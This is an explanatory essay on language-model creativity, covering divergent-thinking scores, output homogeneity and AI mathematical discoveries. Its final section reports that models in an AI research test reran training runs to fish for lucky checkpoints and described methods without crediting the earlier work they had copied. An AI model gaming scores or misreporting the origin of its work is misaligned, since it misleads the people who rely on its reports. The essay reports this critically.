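Doubling the temperature made almost no difference to GPT-5.4, which then used "quasar" in all 40 lists and only 99 different words overall. Command R+, a 2024 model from Cohere, scored well with less repetition. But some of its variety came from breaking the nouns-only rule, with words such as "grandiose" and "annihilate" in its lists at higher temperatures.

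"Quasar" is a good choice the first time, because it is far in meaning from "moss", "teaspoon" and "verdict", and few people would think of it. By the fortieth list, it looks more like a habit than a discovery. The score can't reflect this repetition across lists because it depends only on the distances between words within a list.

Schapiro and colleagues define point creativity as the ability to connect distant concepts in a single response, and distributional creativity as the ability to give distinct responses when asked repeatedly. They suggest that current models can be good at one without being good at the other, a pattern they call jagged creativity. Point creativity may be enough for someone who needs one company name, but distributional creativity matters much more if a thousand people ask the same model for a name.

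### What instruction tuning changes

Part of the explanation seems to lie in instruction tuning, the training that turns a model that merely continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Nakajima and colleagues suspected as much but had no before-and-after comparison. Schapiro and colleagues made one with five models:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Different words before | Different words after |
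|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 84.0 | 341 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 87.6 | 331 | 236 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 | 76.1 | 298 | 120 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2 | 81.2 | 351 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5 | 77.9 | 159 | 99 |
| Average | 77.4 | 81.4 | 296 | 97 |

The loss of variety is clear because it happened in all five models. After tuning, Llama 3.2 3B used only 13 different words in 40 lists, so it gave nearly the same list every time, always including "basket". The gain in score is less certain, because Qwen's score fell and Gemma's unusually large rise accounts for most of the average gain. Some of that rise may come from following the task better, since a model that only continues text may not treat the prompt as an instruction.

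All five models are small. The comparison covers instruction tuning as a whole, so it can't show which part of the training reduces variety.

### Can a word test predict variety?

In the November version of their paper, Schapiro and colleagues conclude that no word test significantly predicts output diversity. In the May version, they had called the conditional Divergent Association Task the best predictor because it correlated at 0.63 with NoveltyBench and 0.25 with Hivemind, but neither correlation was statistically significant. A correlation of 0.63 can miss significance only in a sample of about ten models or fewer, so the November conclusion is safer.

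But a correlation can be real without being significant in a small sample. The Divergent Association Task correlated at 0.11 with Hivemind in up to 21 models, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5. Even a test with a true correlation of 0.5 with diversity would fail to show a significant result about a third of the time in a sample this small.

The Hivemind scores are also rough. Schapiro and colleagues estimated them from a published table that sorts similarities into ranges 0.1 wide, so a score could be wrong by as much as 0.05. The models' scores run only from 0.11 to 0.23, so rounding alone could change the order of many of them. The repeated "quasar" is better evidence that high scores can occur without variety, because it doesn't depend on a correlation.

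Models that scored higher on the Remote Associates Test tended to give less varied answers on Hivemind, with a correlation of −0.55. Controlling for general ability reduced the correlation to almost zero. It probably arose because more capable models solve more of the puzzles and also repeat themselves more. Google's Gemma 2 family shows the same pattern on NoveltyBench, where scores fell from 4.63 for the model with 2 billion parameters to 3.93 for the one with 9 billion and 3.77 for the one with 27 billion.

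### Do different models give the same answers?

If each model has its own habits, people could get variety by using several models. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested this with seven models from different companies and 102 people. Everyone did the Divergent Association Task, the Alternative Uses Task and Forward Flow, which asks for a chain of associations like those in PACE. Wenger and Kenett scored how original each set of answers was, then measured the average semantic distance between one participant's answers and another's:

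| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses Task | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individual models matched or beat people on two of the three tests, but the models' answers were much more alike than people's on all three. Similar phrasing could have caused some of this similarity, so Wenger and Kenett repeated the analysis of the Alternative Uses Task with only one-word answers. The gap shrank but remained large (0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, where higher means more varied). Using models from different companies didn't seem to add much variety, since the answers of five Llama models differed from each other about as much (0.441) as those of unrelated models (0.445).

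On the Alternative Uses Task, a prompt that demanded bold and original answers and promised $200 for the highest score raised the distance between different models' answers from 0.459 to 0.576, closing about two-fifths of the gap with people. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance slightly, to 0.492, so more variety doesn't always mean more creativity.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the source of the Hivemind benchmark, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions. For 79% of model-question pairs, the average cosine similarity between the model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

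Some answers were word-for-word identical. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." These two models may well share training data. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o come from different companies, so it is more surprising that they used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

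### How similar is too similar?

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but note that this isn't a matched baseline for answers to the same question. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief.

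Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 61% of pairs of answers to the same question were above 0.8, two to three times that share. So the answers repeat each other more than the shared question can explain, but less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

The metaphors themselves are more informative than the similarities. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. The figure was 90.2% in data that Jiang and colleagues shared with them from 43 models. Other images included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried, so these figures overstate how repetitive models are in general.

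People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might give that answer very often too. Neither study includes human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them. For now, Wenger and Kenett's study is better evidence that models' answers are more alike than people's. They checked their human results against data that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots became common. However, their study covers only short word tests and models from 2024.

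Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the request made answers more varied. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most language models would say, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify. However, the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers could classify fewer of the answers. They didn't measure the quality of the new metaphors.

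### Are models becoming more alike?

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models from five families, with one release per family in each year from 2024 to 2026. It used 25 measures of similarity, covering content as well as features such as length, grammar and formatting. Over the period, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 that changed significantly.

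Many of the growing differences between models have little to do with ideas. The distance between models grew most, by 169%, in how they end their answers. Measures of content give conflicting results. The distance between embeddings of whole answers fell by 10%, which suggests that models are converging, but the distance rose by 9.6% when answers were matched sentence by sentence.

The second measure, sentence matching, may measure similarity better. Qiu and colleagues had people rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. Sentence matching correlated with these ratings at 0.61, compared with 0.42 for whole-answer embeddings. Hivemind scores rely on whole-answer embeddings, so the lower correlation is a problem for those scores and for any attempt to test whether a word test predicts them.

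Qiu and colleagues also compared two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive stages of training. The average embedding distance between the models was 0.252 after training on example answers, and fell to 0.172 after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The models also became more alike at that stage on measures of sentence matching and shared wording. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced the distance only slightly further, to 0.164.

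## Distant connections in research and mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once asked a scientist in an interview why language models, which have memorised nearly everything people have written down, haven't found one new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice two things causing the same symptom and see a cure. Many writers have since tried to answer him. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in 2023, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." Cowen was less sure when he returned to the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), and added that Patel had heard no good answers.

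### Why knowledge might not be enough

Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), points out that a model's weights stay fixed after training, so it can't learn from its own thoughts. Gwern compares this to severe amnesia, and knows of nobody with that condition who has produced a major new idea. A language model also runs only when someone gives it a task, whereas people keep thinking between tasks and may have an idea in a dream or years later.

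Gwern proposes a daydreaming loop as a remedy. A program picks two random pieces of stored knowledge and prompts a model to find a deep, non-obvious connection between them. A critic, also a language model, rates the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good results go back into the store, where they can be paired with other knowledge. The loop resembles a program version of Mednick's theory, with random draws in place of a flat associative hierarchy.

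Most pairs would lead nowhere, and Gwern guesses that the search could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use. The critic's mistakes may be a bigger problem than the cost. A store of 100,000 ideas contains about 5 billion pairs. If one pair in a million is valuable, there are 5,000 valuable pairs. A critic that wrongly approves 1% of the rest would pass about 50 million worthless pairs along with the good ones. Recognising a good idea is usually easier than having one, and Gwern relies on this, but a model judge that gives nearly every story full marks for creativity would be little help here.

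Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that models can find patterns in data and increasingly write formal proofs, but lack a mechanism for abduction, which means forming a new hypothesis to explain something. His example is general relativity, which Einstein developed with little observational data. The blogger Goedecke doubts that the obstacle is built into the models, because arguments of that kind tend to make inspiration sound supernatural. Goedecke also considers whether models need to do physical experiments, but notes that this wouldn't explain the lack of progress in mathematics. That leaves the possibility that nobody had yet engineered a good system around a model for having ideas.

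### The results that overtook the question

In mathematics, at least, the lack of discoveries didn't last. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported many useful AI results but no world-beating breakthrough. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart.

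Erdős conjectured that the number is at most *n* to a power that approaches 1 as *n* grows. The theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, explains that the model used powerful results from algebraic number theory to construct sets of points with about *n*^(1 + *ε*) such pairs, where *ε* is roughly 10^−38. This gain is tiny, but it disproves the conjecture, which rules out any fixed power above 1. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the power to about 1.014.

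Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the model's result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, the sort of connection Patel had in mind. But number theory wasn't entirely unrelated to the problem. Erdős's own construction was a square grid, and counting equal distances in a grid means counting the ways to write a number as a sum of two squares. For example, 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², so a point well inside a large grid has 12 others at distance 5 and only four at distance 1. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those 12 distances into unit distances. The model used much deeper number theory than this, but someone who knew Erdős's grid had a reason to look to number theory.

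In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced an AI disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map made of polynomials can be reversed. Fortune (2026) reports that other people had verified it by the next morning. In August an OpenAI model solved ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success, so we can't tell from the announcements how often such attempts work.

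These successes answer only part of Patel's question, because people had already stated the problems. Patel imagined a person who notices a cure that nobody has asked for. Cowen's reply has held up better than he expected, since people asked questions and the models found answers. Mathematics also has a critic that almost never approves a bad proof, which Gwern's loop lacks.

### Borrowing from a distant field on purpose

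If models don't look for remote links unprompted, someone can supply one. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) had 140 people and seven language models invent features for ten everyday products, such as a backpack, a car and a chef's knife. For half of the ideas, they had to borrow a property from a randomly assigned source, such as an octopus, a cactus or a symphony orchestra. For the other half, they identified an unmet need of the product's users and proposed a way to meet it.

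This produced 2,800 ideas, half of them from people. OpenAI's o3 rewrote each one as a short product description that didn't mention the source or the user's need. About 1,000 other people rated the ideas from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility, usefulness and whether they deserved investment. Each idea got about ten sets of ratings.

Borrowing raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93, but the study's estimates imply that it lowered the originality of the models' ideas as a group by about 0.12 points. The models' ideas were still rated more original than people's under both instructions, although Llama 3.3 70B's lead on borrowed ideas was small enough to be due to chance. The two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 3.83 and 3.76 on borrowed ideas.

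Liu and colleagues measured the semantic distance between each product and its source using sentences from their Wikipedia articles. More distant pairings led to more original ideas from both people and models. A sofa usually inspired only extra cushioning for a sneaker, while an octopus could inspire many different ideas for a car. For o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, borrowing added only 0.02 points across all the pairings, but 0.12 across the more distant half and 0.24 across the most distant tenth. The 0.02 gain could easily be due to chance, but the two larger gains were statistically significant.

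The largest gain is less certain because it comes from only about ten pairings and because Liu and colleagues singled out these two models for scoring highest in the same experiment. People, by contrast, benefited even when the closer pairings were included. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may already draw on many fields without being told to, as if they had flatter associative hierarchies. The comparison condition could also explain some of people's improvement, since someone trying to meet a practical need may leave out strange ideas.

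People and models also borrowed different things:

| Product and source | A person's idea | A model's idea |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack, cactus | Thorny texture to deter thieves | Tiny spines that collect drinking water from the air |
| Car, pickle | Pickle-green paint with grooves and bumps | Capsules of brine that seal scratches |
| Car, octopus | Eight tentacles instead of wheels | A skin with suction pads for parking on steep walls |

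In terms of Gentner's structure-mapping theory, people mostly borrowed surface features, while models borrowed relations and functions. The study's first author rated all 1,400 borrowed ideas on this, so the result depends on one person's judgement. Lack of effort doesn't seem to fully explain people's choices. When the researchers told several models to answer like a lazy person, the models gave shorter ideas but still borrowed mainly functions. When told to answer like an artist who notices appearances, the models did borrow surface features, suggesting pickle-green cars, for example.

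The difference affected how useful the ideas were. In the most original tenth of each group's borrowed ideas, people's ideas were about as original as the models' but scored 0.81 points lower for usefulness. One person proposed a pickle-inspired desk that is green, smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. It scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness, so it meets the originality requirement in the standard definition of creativity but falls far short on usefulness.

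The models did well at using a distant source, but they did not have to choose it themselves. A mathematician usually has to decide which distant field to borrow from, and that choice may be the hardest part of the work.

### What a proof checker can establish

Calling a mathematical result a creative leap implies that it is correct, that it is new, and that whoever found it connected ideas that are usually far apart. Proof checking establishes only correctness. In the programming language Lean, a program checks every step of a formal proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that people must still make sure the Lean statement means what mathematicians set out to prove.

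Lean doesn't check whether a proof is new, so it would accept one copied from Euclid. It also checks only the finished proof, and a solver could reach the same proof by searching through millions of dead ends or by making a single remote association.

Experts can usually tell whether the answer to a famous open problem is new to history as well as to the model, because they would have heard of an earlier solution. The origins of the methods in the proof are harder to trace. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted that experts might struggle to agree on what counts as a scientific discovery by an AI. With a long proof, they could easily disagree about this even if they all accept the theorem.

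On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model. Fortnow (2026) reports in *OpenAI Math Collection* that only some had Lean versions, and that OpenAI's notes warned that some of the others "could have issues". The next day, OpenAI withdrew three papers and repaired 14 because of a sign error, according to *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

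### A completely new construction

One of the results with a Lean version was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of either determines the value of the other. The conjecture states that if the unknowns can take enough different values, it is NP-hard (believed to have no efficient solution) to distinguish puzzles in which 99% of the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which at most 1% can. It follows that for many optimisation problems, slightly improving on a standard approximation is also NP-hard.

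The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes text messages that Moshkovitz, his wife, sent on the evening of the release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and called it a "crazy recursive construction".

A code here replaces each possible value with a long string of symbols, called a codeword, so that a test can check the value by looking at only a few of the symbols. In the long code, a well-known example, the codeword for the *i*th of *k* values lists the *i*th digit of every string of *k* zeros and ones. With two values, the strings are 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the codeword for the first value is 0011 and the codeword for the second is 0101.

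A noise test picks a string of zeros and ones, flips each digit with a small probability, and checks whether the codeword has the same entry for both versions. If the probability is 10%, a real codeword passes 90% of the time, because each entry depends on only one digit of the string. The entries of a fake codeword might record whether most of the digits are ones. For long strings, that fake passes only about 80% of the time, because flips anywhere in the string can change the majority. The test can therefore detect a codeword that doesn't stand for a single value.

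Moshkovitz wrote that the new proof uses neither the long code nor its more compact relative, the short code. She still thought a proof might exist using another code, the half-space code, which she considered natural. So by "completely new" she meant that the proof's central object was not one specialists had been using. She is well placed to judge this because she knows what people in the field had tried.

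But it was a first impression. Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of OpenAI's proofs so far. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and found its citations often irrelevant and confusing, which makes it hard to tell where an idea came from.

The model's code may be very strange, but inventing a new code was also a familiar strategy. Dor Minzer, a mathematician at MIT, and two graduate students invented one to prove a weaker result, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) and 虎嗅网 report that they posted their paper on 14 September, after Minzer heard rumours of OpenAI's proof. Moshkovitz's messages don't mention two distant fields that the model's code connects, so on present evidence the code is a better example of a new construction than of an associative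 leap.

Experts have described other AI results in similar terms. Aaronson writes that OpenAI's method for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers in about *n*^2.25 steps takes a completely different approach from the one behind the earlier figure of *n*^2.373. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes a mathematician's view that the unit distance result shows AI can have "original ingenious" ideas. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Henry Yuen, a computer scientist whose research area was among those affected in August, describes being struck by a "simple, easy-to-describe" example of a kind of group that mathematicians had been looking for. The simplicity or surprise of a method doesn't show whether the model found it by association or by search.

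### Whose idea was the Navier–Stokes proof?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. There is a $1 million prize for settling whether their solutions always stay well behaved or can "blow up", for example by reaching infinite speed at some point. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved in 88 hours that a blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof has a version in Lean, so a computer can check that it is correct.

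Much of the strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a new solution that blows up. In their version, the force driving the fluid became too rough to satisfy the terms of the prize, so the remaining step was to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. On this account, the agents finished a known approach. The last step may well have needed ingenious ideas, but humans chose the strategy, which few others were following.

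Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been taking the same approach with the help of several AI models. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, they published a blowup result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI says it started its own effort on 1 September, the day it heard rumours that others had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Buckmaster suspects that the company had learned more than the rumours, because the smooth-force approach was rare and he had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

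OpenAI denies that its employees or agents saw the pair's work before it was public. But it also said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. In another statement, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months could not have influenced the system in any way. Both statements could be true, because the pair had been working on the project for most of a year and the data could have come from before those two months.

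The model could therefore have learned of the approach from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, from data about how people used OpenAI's products, or from staff who had heard the rumours and chose what the agents should try. It could also have worked out the approach from the problem itself. This would be much stronger evidence of a leap, but the finished proof might look the same in every case. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the two groups' approaches appear to differ, but Buckmaster disputes this.

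Even a vague rumour can help, as hints did with the brainteasers, because a solver can learn from it that a problem is within reach and which version to attack. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, wrote to Alpöge that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input" and offered to share the human prompts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. The prompts would show what people had told the agents at the time, but not what the model had already learned in training.

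### Two models try to invent a training method

A test can avoid some of this uncertainty by using an idea that appeared after a model's training data ended. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The model had to invent a training method for language models that improved on a strong existing one. Its method was compared with SDPO, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Unlike tests in which judges rate short research ideas, this one required the model to build its method and show that it worked.

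OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, and with the out-of-scope parts left out, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve on the existing one.

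Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Both models described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work, although their own reasoning showed that they had relied on it. They also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model being trained that happened to score well. Someone reading only the write-ups could have credited the models with a new idea and a real improvement.

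The models didn't necessarily fail for lack of ideas, since carrying out a good idea was evidently difficult even for models that didn't have to think of it. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched its results. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

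SDPO is also a demanding standard because it is a published success from a field where many researchers try many ideas and most failures go unpublished. The test covers only this method so far. Each model's experiments cost thousands of dollars, while Bubeck put the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes proof at several million. The two tasks also differ in the feedback a model gets. Lean checks definitively whether a proof is correct, but a training run's score depends partly on luck, which the models in Epoch AI's test learned to exploit.
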